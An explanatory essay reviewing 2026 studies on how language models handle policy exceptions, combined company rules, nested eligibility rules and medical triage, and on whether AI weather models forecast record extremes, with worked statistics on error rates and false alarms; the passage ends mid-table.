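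Models had to list every rule that the chatbot had broken, and the table counts only lists that were exactly right.

| | Separate rules | Exceptions and conditions added | Made-up vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of rules | 16.1 | 28.7 | 33.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 52.7% | 19.3% | 3.5% |

Exceptions may not be the only cause of the drop from the first column to the second, because the policies also got longer, and a longer policy offers more chances to make a mistake. If GPT-5.5's errors are independent and equally likely on every rule, 54.0% exact matches on 16.1-rule policies implies that it judges about 96% of individual rules correctly. At that accuracy, it would get 33% of the 28.7-rule policies exactly right. It actually got 35.3%, so length alone could explain its whole decline at this step. The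 same calculation gives 38% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 32% for Grok 4.3. Both scored well below these figures, so the added rules do seem to have been harder for them.

The types of rules that models got wrong provide better evidence. When the rules were separate, nearly all errors were on rules that the conversation clearly either followed or broke. When exceptions were added, most models made more errors on exception rules than on any other type, even though exceptions were only 19% of the rules. On inspection, Zhang and colleagues found that models often applied exceptions wrongly. A model would focus on a phrase that resembled the exception's condition and miss other parts of the conversation that ruled it out. It might then waive a rule that still applied.

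That is the opposite of refusing to buy flour. The same model could plausibly be too reluctant to make unwritten exceptions and too quick to apply written ones, and a firm that corrects the first problem may make the second worse.

Much of the difficulty is in finding and assembling the relevant rules. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 about one rule at a time and supplied only the relevant parts of the policy, its exact matches on policies with exceptions rose from 35.3% to 51.5%. GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, a model built for checking policies, rose from 2.0% to 42.3%. More reasoning time also helped GPT-5.5 on interacting rules but made little difference on separate ones.

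Possible errors in the answer key make the absolute scores less trustworthy. Models wrote the policies, and other models chose the correct labels by majority vote. Experts who reviewed random samples agreed with the labels more than 90% of the time. Exact matching requires every label in a policy to match the key, so even a few errors matter. If just 1% of the labels were wrong, and the mistakes were spread evenly, a perfect model would match the key on only about 75% of policies averaging 28.7 rules.

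### Several policies in one request

A customer's question can fall under more than one company policy. For example, a person with diabetes might ask a food company's chatbot which lunch to choose. One policy allows the chatbot to describe products, and another forbids it from giving personal medical advice. The right reply describes the lunches without giving medical advice. The ban in effect limits the permission, even though neither policy is written as an exception to the other.

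*Beyond Single-Policy* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces COPAL, a test with 900 requests and 30 invented companies, which have 882 rules between them. Nearly all the requests involve two or three rules. The researchers also split the requests into parts that involved one rule each and gave these to five of the nine models tested. Those five failed on 2.42% to 4.15% of the single-rule parts and on 15.89% to 49.33% of the combined requests. Across all nine models, the average failure rate on the combined requests was 33.1%. GPT-5.5 had the lowest rate and DeepSeek-V3.2 the highest.

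Because three rules give a model three chances to fail, an error rate of 4.15% per rule would rise to about 12% if the failures were independent. Even the best model had a higher error rate than that on the combined requests, so the combination itself made them harder. Models often gave the forbidden information along with the permitted part, or withheld both. Seven of the nine models made the most errors on rules that require a step first, such as a check before the chatbot releases information.

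Still, the researchers designed each request to provoke failure by targeting a known weak point, such as leaking a protected detail while disclosing a permitted one. When they combined rules in the same way without this targeting, two models failed on 10.69% of requests, compared with 31.94% with it. The lower rate is close to what independent errors would produce. The 33.1% figure therefore reflects performance on hard combinations, and models would probably do better on ordinary requests.

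Of 1,000 real chatbot exchanges that people labelled for the study, 47.6% involved more than one policy, and those were about three times as likely to go wrong. The automatic judge tends to undercount errors. Compared with human labels on 200 replies, it missed 30% of the errors and rarely flagged errors that weren't there.

### Working through a nested exception

Legislation and insurance contracts often contain exceptions to exceptions. The simplest pattern is "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B", which has four combinations of B and C.

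| Does B apply? | Does C apply? | Is A required? |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes, since there is no exception for C to cancel |
| Yes | No | No |
| Yes | Yes | Yes, since C cancels the exception |

An applicant therefore qualifies if they have A, or if B applies and C does not. In logical notation this is A ∨ (B ∧ ¬C), where ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not".

A reader can get this rule badly wrong and still score well. An applicant may or may not have each of A, B and C, so there are eight possible cases. A reader who ignores the exceptions and passes only applicants with A gets one case wrong, by rejecting someone who should pass. A reader who remembers B but forgets C also gets one case wrong, by accepting someone who should fail. Both would score 87.5% on a test that covered every case equally.

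In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a case before a tribunal in British Columbia, an airline's chatbot left out a limit on an exception. Passengers pay the ordinary fare unless they qualify for the bereavement fare, which Air Canada did not grant for travel that had already taken place. When Jake Moffatt asked about reduced fares after a grandmother's death, the chatbot said it was possible to apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, including after the trip. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had said. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The case shows that a company can be held liable when its chatbot leaves out a condition, but it is not evidence about LLMs in particular, because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind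 of chatbot it was.

### A benchmark of nested rules

Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested models on rules with this structure. All three work for Aethis, which sells a competing rule engine called the Eligibility Module. The engine stores rules as logical formulas and evaluates them with conventional software. It scored 100% on the company's own benchmark, but that result means little because the benchmark's correct answers come from the same formal rules that the engine runs.

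Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each gave correct answers for all 43 scenarios about the English-language requirement for British citizenship, which applicants can meet by several separate routes. The researchers then used an invented law on certifying spacecraft crew. An applicant needs 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence (A). People aged 60 or over are exempt (B), except on orbital missions (C). Anyone with 1,000 flight hours is exempt regardless (D). The formula becomes A ∨ (B ∧ ¬C) ∨ D.

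In March 2026, Opus 4.6 got 61 of the 68 spacecraft scenarios right. In each of the other seven, it rejected someone who should have qualified. One was a 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence, who qualifies under D. The model seems to have tied the exemption for experienced pilots to the one for age. Simpson and colleagues ran each of the seven scenarios ten times, and Opus 4.6 gave the wrong answer all 70 times, so repeating the question and taking the majority answer would not have helped.

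GPT-5.4 got all 68 scenarios right in the same month, so at least one model could already handle nested exceptions. The set is also harder than a random sample, because the researchers wrote 20 of the scenarios after seeing where models failed.

They next tried a prompt that told Opus 4.6 to evaluate each exemption separately and warned it about chains of exceptions. Wrongful rejections fell from seven to four. But the model also approved 20 applicants who did not qualify, including people with 499 flight hours and people whose medical certificates had expired. It had approved none before, and its score fell to 44 out of 68. Whether that trade is acceptable depends on how much harm each kind of error does, and for spacecraft crew it presumably isn't. GPT-5.4 made only one error with the same prompt. This was the only corrective prompt they report in full, so another might work better, including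 for Opus.

### The same name, a different score

In April 2026, about six weeks after the first run, Simpson and colleagues repeated the spacecraft test.

| Model | March 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 68 of 68 | not retested |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | not tested | 68 of 68 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61 of 68 | 67 of 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62 of 68 | 60 of 68 |

Most of Opus 4.6's failures had disappeared, though its name had not changed and the researchers knew of no announced change. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because the model now got at least six scenarios right that it had previously failed on all ten attempts. Sonnet 4.6 did worse by two scenarios, which could easily be chance. On a separate set of 58 insurance questions, GPT-5.4 missed two in March and none in April.

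Simpson and colleagues conclude that the companies changed the models without announcing it. They may be right, but a change in the test could have produced the same results. They describe the prompt and test software as identical, yet the script they name for the April run differs from the one they list for reproducing the original benchmark. In an earlier version of the study, GPT-5.3 scored 27% on some insurance questions, which they corrected to 64% after finding that their software had cut off some of its answers. They later withdrew a claim about GPT-5.4's reasoning settings because they couldn't reproduce it. To their credit, they published both corrections and the data. An outside group could settle the matter by running the same scenarios at regular intervals.

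Whatever the cause, an immigration adviser who tested Opus 4.6 in March and added checks for its seven failures would have had mostly the wrong checks in April. An adviser who tested Sonnet 4.6 could not have counted on its failures going away over time. A score for a model that runs on a company's servers therefore needs a test date, and the test has to be repeated.

The gap on nested rules had also become small by then. Simpson and colleagues wrote 20 more insurance scenarios, making them as difficult as they could, and the four model configurations they tested got between 18 and 20 right. Three of the four got the same scenario wrong by granting cover that the policy excluded. Twenty scenarios are too few to rank the four configurations reliably.

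### Leaving the logic to a program

Aethis's remedy is to have a model extract the facts of a case and let a conventional program apply the rule to them. Some evidence from outside the company's own benchmark supports this. On 94 questions about hearsay from LegalBench, a public collection of legal tasks, Sonnet 4.6 answered 76.6% correctly by itself and 90.4% when it only supplied the facts to the program. For Opus 4.7, the improvement was smaller, from 83.0% to 86.2%. These figures probably overstate the program's benefit, because the researchers had refined its guidance while looking at questions from the same test. On six other LegalBench tasks, which they chose at random, the program's lead over these two models was too small to be statistically significant. Most of those tasks involve classifying a single clause, which leaves little logic for a program to handle.

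The program also needs a correct version of the rule. At Aethis, a model drafts it from the legal text, and the draft has to pass test cases that specialists write. If the draft omits an exception, the engine will make the same mistake on every case the exception covers. It also can't grant an exception that nobody wrote down. A customer whose shirt arrived torn would get the same refusal from the engine as from most of the models, unless someone had added a rule about damaged deliveries.

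## Do errors concentrate where the stakes are highest?

A shop that wrongly refuses a return may lose a customer, but a person in respiratory failure may die if a chatbot tells them to see a doctor tomorrow. The common claim that AI systems are unfit for such high-stakes decisions can mean several things, only one of which is about the model's accuracy.

### Harder cases, costlier errors and stricter limits

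A model may get more high-stakes cases wrong because they are harder. Researchers can test this by comparing a model's success rates on dangerous and harmless cases.

Errors may also do more harm in high-stakes cases. A model that gives wrong advice to 2% of patients with colds and 2% of patients with strokes will probably do most of its harm to the stroke patients.

Finally, the people responsible may accept fewer errors when the stakes are higher. A hospital might tolerate bad advice on one cold in fifty but insist that a chatbot miss no more than one stroke in a thousand. A chatbot that gets one case in fifty wrong for both conditions would meet the first limit and fail the second, although it is no worse on strokes than on colds. The hospital sets these limits and can consider more than the harm an error would do, such as how often the nurses on its telephone line miss a stroke.

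These problems need different remedies. Training on dangerous cases may help if the model makes more errors on them. If the problem is how much harm each error does, a nurse can check the advice before the patient acts on it.

Medical triage, the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care, is a good test of whether dangerous cases are harder, because the same model receives both trivial and life-threatening complaints. Under-triage is advising less urgent care than the patient's condition requires, and over-triage is advising more. Hager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models in clinical decision-making*, found an earlier generation of models brittle in demanding clinical decisions.

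### The ChatGPT Health study

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) collected 960 responses from it between 9 and 11 January for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*.

They wrote two versions of each of 30 medical scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and the other with added findings such as blood tests. Three doctors independently chose the right level of urgency, on a four-level scale, for each of the 60 resulting vignettes, or short case descriptions. Half of the vignettes had only one right level, and the other half had two neighbouring levels that were acceptable.

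Each vignette then ran under 16 conditions, all variants of the same case. They varied the patient's race (Black or white), the patient's gender (man or woman), whether the patient faced an obstacle such as poor insurance, and whether the patient passed on someone else's opinion, such as a friend's view that the symptoms were nothing serious.

The table covers the vignettes with a single right answer.

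| Correct advice | Vignettes | Responses | Correct | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% | Too urgent |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% | |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% | |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48.4% | Not urgent enough |

ChatGPT Health erred most often on the most and least urgent cases. In 51.6% of its responses to emergencies, it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. Its error rate was even higher for patients who only needed to stay at home, though it never sent any of them to the emergency department.

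The 52% comes from 33 of 64 responses to four vignettes, which describe only two illnesses. These are a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a shortage of insulin lets acids build up in the blood. ChatGPT Health under-triaged asthma in 28 of 32 responses but ketoacidosis in only 5 of 32. The trade newsletter Healthcare Brew (2026) reported that ChatGPT Health didn't tell ketoacidosis patients to go to hospital, but it did in 27 of 32 responses.

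In a supplementary test, Ramaswamy and colleagues gave ChatGPT Health four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), meningitis and a tear in the aorta. It sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses. Pooling these with the first 64 lowers the under-triage rate from 52% to 17%. Neither rate estimates how often the product misses emergencies in general, because the six illnesses were not chosen to represent the emergencies that people bring to a chatbot.

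In its explanations for the asthma cases, ChatGPT Health identified the patient's raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor ventilation, but discounted it because the patient was still speaking in full sentences. It misjudged the urgency even though its output included the relevant medical fact.

Other people's opinions affected the recommendations mainly in borderline cases. When the patient quoted someone who played down the symptoms, or sometimes exaggerated them, the recommendation changed in 13.3% of responses, compared with 3.3% without such a remark. The published odds ratio of 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6) is larger than this fourfold difference because it comes from a statistical model that compares each vignette with itself. Only 21 of the 40 changes were towards less urgent care, and 30 of the 32 that followed a remark stayed within the range the doctors considered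 acceptable. In cases with one right answer, the remarks had no significant effect.

A less noticed result about suicidal patients is just as worrying. ChatGPT Health is supposed to show a banner with a crisis line when someone may be at risk. For a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only symptoms, but in none of the 16 when it also included normal blood test results, which have no bearing on the risk. The banner appeared for only four of 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts.

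### How much the prompt mattered

An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew that the study's design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". The company also said it built the tool for continuing conversations in which users add context, according to eWeek's *Would ChatGPT Health Recognize Your Medical Emergency?*. The prompt did require the model to choose a single letter from A to D, even if it would normally ask a question first. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that free conversation might produce more hedged advice, but they reply that a system that fails with clean clinical information is unlikely to do better when patients leave things out.

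Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* by giving the same 60 vignettes to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used only the basic variant of each vignette, which has no obstacles to care and no quoted opinions. They varied whether the message kept its original wording or was reworded to sound like a patient's, and whether the model answered with a letter or in its own words. Two of the six models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also acted as judges, converting the free answers into letters.

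| Message | Answer | Within the accepted range, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with the full original instructions | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's wording | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's wording | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Accuracy over all the vignettes hardly changed, but the emergency rate tripled between the first row and the third. The judges had given the label "within 24–48 hours" to every free-text answer they scored as under-triaging an emergency. Many of these answers recommended faster care than that label suggests. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones immediately, be seen the same day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or unavailable. The scale has no level for same-day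 care, so the judges had to round the advice up or down.

The results don't fit OpenAI's complaint neatly, because requiring the model to answer with a letter produced fewer apparent misses. Fraile Navarro and colleagues had found the reverse in an earlier experiment with their own scenarios. On one asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 attempts when it had to give a letter and in all 25 when it answered freely. An early version of their paper argued that natural conversation restores triage performance, but they have since withdrawn that as a general claim.

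The letter format can't by itself explain part of the original finding. When given the original prompt, which used the same format, all six models chose the emergency department every time for the asthma patient whose vignette included test results. ChatGPT Health had done so in only 3 of 16 variants. It ran on a small model, GPT-5 mini, at the time, which may partly explain the difference.

For the asthma patient without test results, however, the six models mostly fell short of recommending emergency care in every format, as ChatGPT Health did. Either all of these systems share a weakness or the answer key is too strict. The doctor who audited the replication did not think the patient clearly needed the emergency department, while the three doctors in the original study did. One doctor's disagreement isn't enough to reject the key, but this vignette accounts for 15 of the 33 errors behind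 the 52%.

The replication tested models through a programming interface, not ChatGPT Health itself, which was unavailable in the researchers' region. Its emergency rates are based on only four vignettes. The results show that the 52% figure is not a stable property of current models, but they can't rule out the same problem in ChatGPT Health.

### Emergencies in other specialties

In *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), Mount Sinai's press release about its researchers' study, Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School, who was not involved in the work, called LLMs "least safe at the clinical extremes". But studies of psychiatry and urology found that models did best on emergencies.

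*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots on 112 vignettes, 28 at each of four levels of urgency. The chatbots recognised 94.4% of emergencies. They were right on 52.4% of cases that needed attention within 24–48 hours, 19.6% of those that needed it within a week, and 46.2% of routine cases. In 763 of the 786 errors, the chatbot rated the case as more urgent than it was.

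The test conditions favoured the chatbots. Claude Opus 4.6, itself one of the 15 chatbots tested, wrote the patients' messages, which had a median length of 564 words and contained every fact needed for the decision. The instructions also defined the four levels. When the researchers removed the definitions and asked for a one-sentence recommendation, the chatbots still recognised 96.2% of emergencies, so their success didn't depend on the explicit scale. Several of the researchers work for Microsoft, which sells health chatbots.

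*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 50 vignettes in Chinese, three times each. Two urologists classified the models' open-ended answers as recommending immediate emergency care, an ordinary outpatient visit or observation at home. Four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised every emergency in every attempt. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, at 93.3%. The models had more trouble telling the other two levels apart, and recognised between 51.5% and 87.9% of the patients who could stay at home.

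An answer could send the patient to the right place and still be unsafe. One vignette described paraphimosis, a trapped foreskin that can cut off the blood supply. Kimi and DeepSeek recommended emergency care but added detailed instructions for treating it by hand at home. The urologists judged these instructions unsafe because repeated failed attempts could delay treatment.

*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite pattern for questions about breathing problems. The study put 150 questions to three chatbots through their ordinary websites. The questions were split equally between low, moderate and high risk, with high risk meaning that the patient needed emergency care. Doctors rated the answers without knowing which model had written them.

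| | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers, low risk | 96% | 92% | 88% |
| Acceptable answers, moderate risk | 90% | 84% | 76% |
| Acceptable answers, high risk | 78% | 68% | 58% |
| Under-triage, high risk | 8% | 16% | 22% |

*Large language models for late-life depression* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reported a similar result from 90 questions asked from the point of view of patients and their carers. Of the 30 high-risk questions, ChatGPT under-triaged 16.7%, Gemini 26.7% and Doubao, a Chinese chatbot, 36.7%. ChatGPT answered 63.3% of the high-risk questions acceptably, compared with 86.7% of the rest. Five of the six researchers also worked on the respiratory study, which had a similar design, so the two studies do not independently confirm each other.

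Two smaller pieces of evidence also conflict. In *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice*, models given an ordinary prompt recognised both emergency cases every time, but only 13.4% of cases suitable for self-care. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* reports that one model tested on symptom descriptions in Japanese repeatedly under-triaged urgent cases with clear warning signs.

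### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Systems | Emergency vignettes or questions | Answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | ChatGPT Health | 4, on two illnesses | Letter | 52% |
| Fraile Navarro and colleagues | 6 models | The same 4 | Letter or free text | 17–50% |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | 15 models | 28 | Letter | 5.5% |
| Cai and colleagues | 6 models | 25 | Free text | 0–7% |
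| Xiao and colleagues, respiratory | 3 chatbots | 50 | Free text | 8–22% |
| Xiao and colleagues, depression | 3 chatbots | 30 | Free text | 17–37% |

Differences between models can't fully explain why under-triage rates vary between studies, since the same model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, under-triaged 16% of the respiratory emergencies and 27% of the emergencies in the depression study. Free text doesn't explain the variation either, because studies that used it had both the lowest rates and some of the highest.

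One cause is where each model draws the line between levels. A model might give every patient an urgency score from 0 to 100 and send anyone above 70 to the emergency department. Lowering the line to 50 would catch more emergencies, and sending everyone would catch them all, but both changes would also send in more people who could have waited. The model would be no better at telling the two groups apart.

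Weilnhammer and colleagues found that their chatbots ranked patients in much the same order and differed mainly in where they drew the lines between levels of urgency. Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies also tended to over-triage more. The chatbots treated 47.6% of the cases one level below an emergency as emergencies, so their 94.4% accuracy on emergencies partly reflects caution. In urology, though, the models could tell emergency and non-urgent patients apart. DeepSeek and Qwen caught every emergency and sent no non-urgent patients to the emergency department.

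ChatGPT Health leaned the other way, choosing the less urgent option in 72.7% of borderline cases where the doctors accepted either emergency care or a visit within 24–48 hours. A system that tends to choose the middle of a scale will do worst at both ends, even if the cases there are no harder to understand. Errors on emergencies can only understate the urgency, because emergency care is the top of the scale, and errors on patients who should stay at home can only overstate it.

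A stricter standard for high-risk questions may also account for some of the fall in acceptable answers in the respiratory study. An acceptable answer had to mention every essential warning sign wherever warning signs were relevant, so answers to high-risk questions could fail in more ways.

Looking only at whether the advice had an acceptable level of urgency avoids that problem. By this measure, ChatGPT-5.5 was right on 84% of high-risk questions and 91% of the others. The figures were 72% and 87% for Gemini, and 62% and 82% for Grok. All three did worse on high-risk questions, but the published counts are inconsistent. ChatGPT-5.5 gave 42 acceptable recommendations and 4 that were too lenient on the 50 high-risk questions. The remaining four answers can't have been too urgent, so they must have contained no recommendation, yet the study lists only two such answers in all 150. Gemini and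 Grok have similar discrepancies of at least three and two answers, respectively. If all the unexplained answers were acceptable, ChatGPT-5.5's gap would almost disappear, while Gemini and Grok would still do clearly worse on high-risk questions.

Errors seem to depend more on the kind of emergency than on whether the case is an emergency. ChatGPT Health recognised strokes but discounted a dangerous blood result in a patient who could still talk normally. In the psychiatric cases that chatbots missed, they often identified a severe deterioration but did not recommend emergency care because the patient had no active suicidal intent or current violence. One urology vignette described a 58-year-old man with diabetes who had numbness and swelling between the genitals and anus, along with a low fever. These can be early signs of Fournier gangrene, a fast-spreading infection that requires surgery.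 Claude recommended a clinic visit "today or tomorrow" and emergency care only if the fever rose, the swelling spread or the pain became severe.

In all three examples, the model gave too much weight to the absence of a familiar sign. This pattern is the best candidate for a real difference in difficulty, but researchers examined these examples because the models had failed. A proper test would take one illness, write a classic and an atypical version of equal urgency, and compare the results. The textbook cases in the ChatGPT Health study are suggestive, but they involve different illnesses from the ones the model missed.

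### What overall accuracy hides

Researchers include many emergencies in their tests to measure performance on them. Emergencies made up half of the urology vignettes and a third of the respiratory questions. The share is probably much smaller among people who ask a chatbot about their health, so failures on emergencies would barely change the average performance across those users.

Suppose 2% of cases are emergencies, and a system is right on 48% of those and 95% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is

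0.02 × 0.48 + 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.941

or 94.1%. Among 10,000 people there would be 200 emergencies, and the system would miss 104 of them. The 48% is ChatGPT Health's result on its four emergency vignettes. The 2% and the 95% are invented, and the latter is generous, since ChatGPT Health was right on about 69% of the non-emergency responses with a single correct answer.

A system that missed all 200 emergencies but was right on 96% of the other cases would also score 94.1%. If the first system improved from 48% to 100% on emergencies, its overall accuracy would rise by only one percentage point, to 95.1%. A developer watching the average could easily mistake that improvement for noise.

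Reporting the rate for emergencies separately solves this problem but doesn't show how many people the system sends to the emergency department needlessly. Suppose a cautious system catches 95% of emergencies and sends in 10% of everyone else. In the same group of 10,000, it would send 190 people with emergencies and 980 without, so only about one in six of the people it sent would have an emergency. Whether this is better than missing more emergencies depends on the harm from each kind of error and on how many extra patients the hospital can see.

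### From good advice to the right decision

All of these tests score a model's answer, but the patient decides what to do. In a randomised study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) found that models did better alone than members of the public did with the models' help. Ramaswamy and colleagues, citing this work, point out that people under-report their symptoms and misapply even correct advice.

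Small losses at each step add up. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of patients mention the decisive symptom, the model is right in 95% of those conversations, and 80% of the patients who get the right advice follow it. About 61% of all patients will then get the right advice and follow it. A perfect model would raise this to 64%, while getting every patient to mention the symptom would raise it to 76%. Patients can also avoid harm from a bad answer, for instance by going to hospital despite being told to wait.

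This gives some support to OpenAI's point about conversation, since a chatbot that asks good questions could draw out the missing symptom. None of the triage studies in the table allowed that, because each scored the model's reply to a single message. In the replication, 37% of the free-text answers included a direct question to the patient, which went unanswered. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose writing the patient's replies in advance, so that every model can ask its questions and receive the same facts. That would test whether the model asks for the right information, but it wouldn't account for patients who ignore the advice.

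Evidence from actual patients is scarce. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues, 2026) searched for studies up to November 2025 that had tested triage tools in real primary care. Only four qualified, and none of them tested an LLM, since all four tested tools that follow fixed rules or decision trees.

Even these simpler tools had no agreed measure of safety. Reported under-triage ranged from 2% to 17.2%, but the study with the lowest rate counted only missed urgent cases that could have caused harm. The Finnish study with the highest rate also reported that 97.6% of its 877 assessments were safe, because it counted advice less cautious than a nurse's as unsafe only if the tool had missed an urgent need for care. None of the four studies systematically assessed whether patients came to harm. A hospital that wants to limit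 missed emergencies to one in a thousand therefore can't learn from this review whether any LLM meets that limit.

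## Do AI weather models fail on record-breaking extremes?

In 2026, researchers using largely the same public archive of forecasts reached opposite conclusions about whether AI forecasts get worse when the weather is most extreme. This question should be easier to settle than one about triage, where the right answer is a doctor's opinion and doctors disagree. Forecasts can be checked against the actual weather a few days later, and a single year supplies thousands of rare cases.

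The AI weather models in this dispute work with temperatures, winds and pressures, whereas LLMs work with text. Both raise the question of whether good average performance hides failures on rare and dangerous cases.

### Two ways to forecast the weather

A physics-based model starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state and uses the equations of motion to calculate how it will change. The best known is HRES, the high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

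An AI weather model is a neural network trained on past weather, usually from ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's weather over several decades. The network takes in the state of the atmosphere and predicts the state some hours later, then uses that prediction as the next input. It can produce a forecast in minutes on a single graphics processor, but most AI models still need a physics-based system to supply the starting state.

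During training, developers adjust the network to make its average error as small as possible, and they usually measure error by its square. Suppose the temperature in five days will be either 30 °C or 40 °C, with equal probability. A forecast of 35 °C is always wrong by 5 degrees, so its squared error is 25. A forecast of 40 °C is right half the time and wrong by 10 degrees otherwise, which gives an average squared error of 50. In general, for a forecast x of an uncertain temperature Y with mean μ,

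E[(x − Y)²] = Var(Y) + (x − μ)²

The first term doesn't depend on the forecast, so the best choice is x = μ, the average of the possible outcomes. If the local record is 38 °C, a network trained this way will never forecast a record here, although one will occur half the time. HRES runs a single simulation, which might give 30 °C or 40 °C. Its average squared error is larger, but it sometimes forecasts the record.

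### The case against the AI models

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared HRES with the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. They divided the world's land, except Antarctica, into about 244,000 grid cells. They counted a value as a record if it was beyond anything in ERA5 for that cell and calendar month between 1979 and 2017. An unusually mild January day can therefore be a heat record, so not every record was dangerous.

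In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. One heatwave can break records in many neighbouring grid cells, so these records are not independent events. With two readings a day, heat records were about one in 1,100 cases, too few to have much effect on an average.

Over all cases, GraphCast and FuXi forecast temperature more accurately than HRES at most lead times (the time between a forecast and the weather it predicts), and all three AI models did better on wind. But HRES forecast record-breaking heat, cold and wind more accurately than the AI models at almost every lead time. Its advantage was largest at short lead times and shrank beyond five days. The results for 2018 showed the same pattern.

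The AI models forecast too few records, and their forecasts for the records that did occur were not extreme enough. This shortfall grew almost linearly with the margin over the previous record. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models have trouble extrapolating, as if the most extreme value in the training data put a soft cap on their forecasts. In a Karlsruhe Institute of Technology press release (KIT, 2026), co-author Sebastian Engelke said that physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events.

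However, a local record isn't necessarily new to a network trained on global data. The United Kingdom first reached 40 °C in July 2022, but many other countries had already been that hot. GraphCast predicted Dubai's record rainfall in 2024 well, possibly because it resembled earlier extremes elsewhere.

### Why testing only on record days rewards too many warnings

In a hypothetical period of 1,000 days, 10 break a record. One forecaster warns of a record every day. Another warns on 12 days, 7 of which break a record.

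| | Warns every day | Warns on 12 days |
|---|---|---|
| Records caught | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| False alarms | 990 | 5 |
| Warnings that were right | 1% | 58% |
| Days forecast correctly | 1% | 99.2% |

If a test includes only the 10 record days, a forecaster who warns every day gets a perfect score without knowing anything about the weather, because the test leaves out the 990 days with false alarms. As in triage, overall accuracy isn't a good guide either, because someone who never warned would score 99%. Warning every day is the better policy only if a missed record does more harm than about 328 false alarms.

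Statisticians call this problem the forecaster's dilemma. It also affects temperature forecasts. In the earlier example, a forecaster who always predicts 40 °C has no error on the days that reach 40 °C.

Zhang and colleagues ran checks that avoid the dilemma or account for false alarms. In one, they compared HRES and GraphCast only where both had forecast a record. In another, they compared how often each model's warnings were right when both caught the same share of records. HRES did better in both checks, so the dilemma alone isn't enough to dismiss their finding.

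*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) weakens the argument that AI weather models have a cap on the extremes they can forecast. It proves that even an ideal forecast of the mean falls short on days selected because they turned out extreme, and that raising the threshold can widen the gap. For example, suppose temperatures follow a bell curve around 35 °C with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, and the forecast is always 35 °C. The average error over all days is zero. Days above 37 °C average about 38.1 °C, so the forecast is about 3 degrees too low on those days. On days above 39 °C, it is nearly 5 degrees too low on average, even though nothing limits the forecast.

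This proof explains why an AI model's shortfall would grow, but not why HRES's was smaller. Suppose HRES forecast 30 °C or 40 °C at random, regardless of which occurred. On the days that reached 40 °C, it would be 5 degrees too low on average, just like the constant forecast of 35 °C, and its squared error would be larger. HRES's advantage on records must therefore come from something else. It may forecast extremes too often, the data used to check the forecasts may be biased towards it, or its forecasts may contain better information about extremes.

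### Missed records and false alarms

*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) examined how often each model forecast a record. Zhang was also the lead author of the original study. The new paper compared HRES with versions of GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and a newer AI model, Aurora, on forecasts for 2022, all starting from the same ECMWF data. The table converts the published rates into numbers per 100 records that occurred, pooled over lead times from one to ten days.

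| | Heat: caught | Heat: false alarms | Cold: caught | Cold: false alarms | Wind: caught | Wind: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
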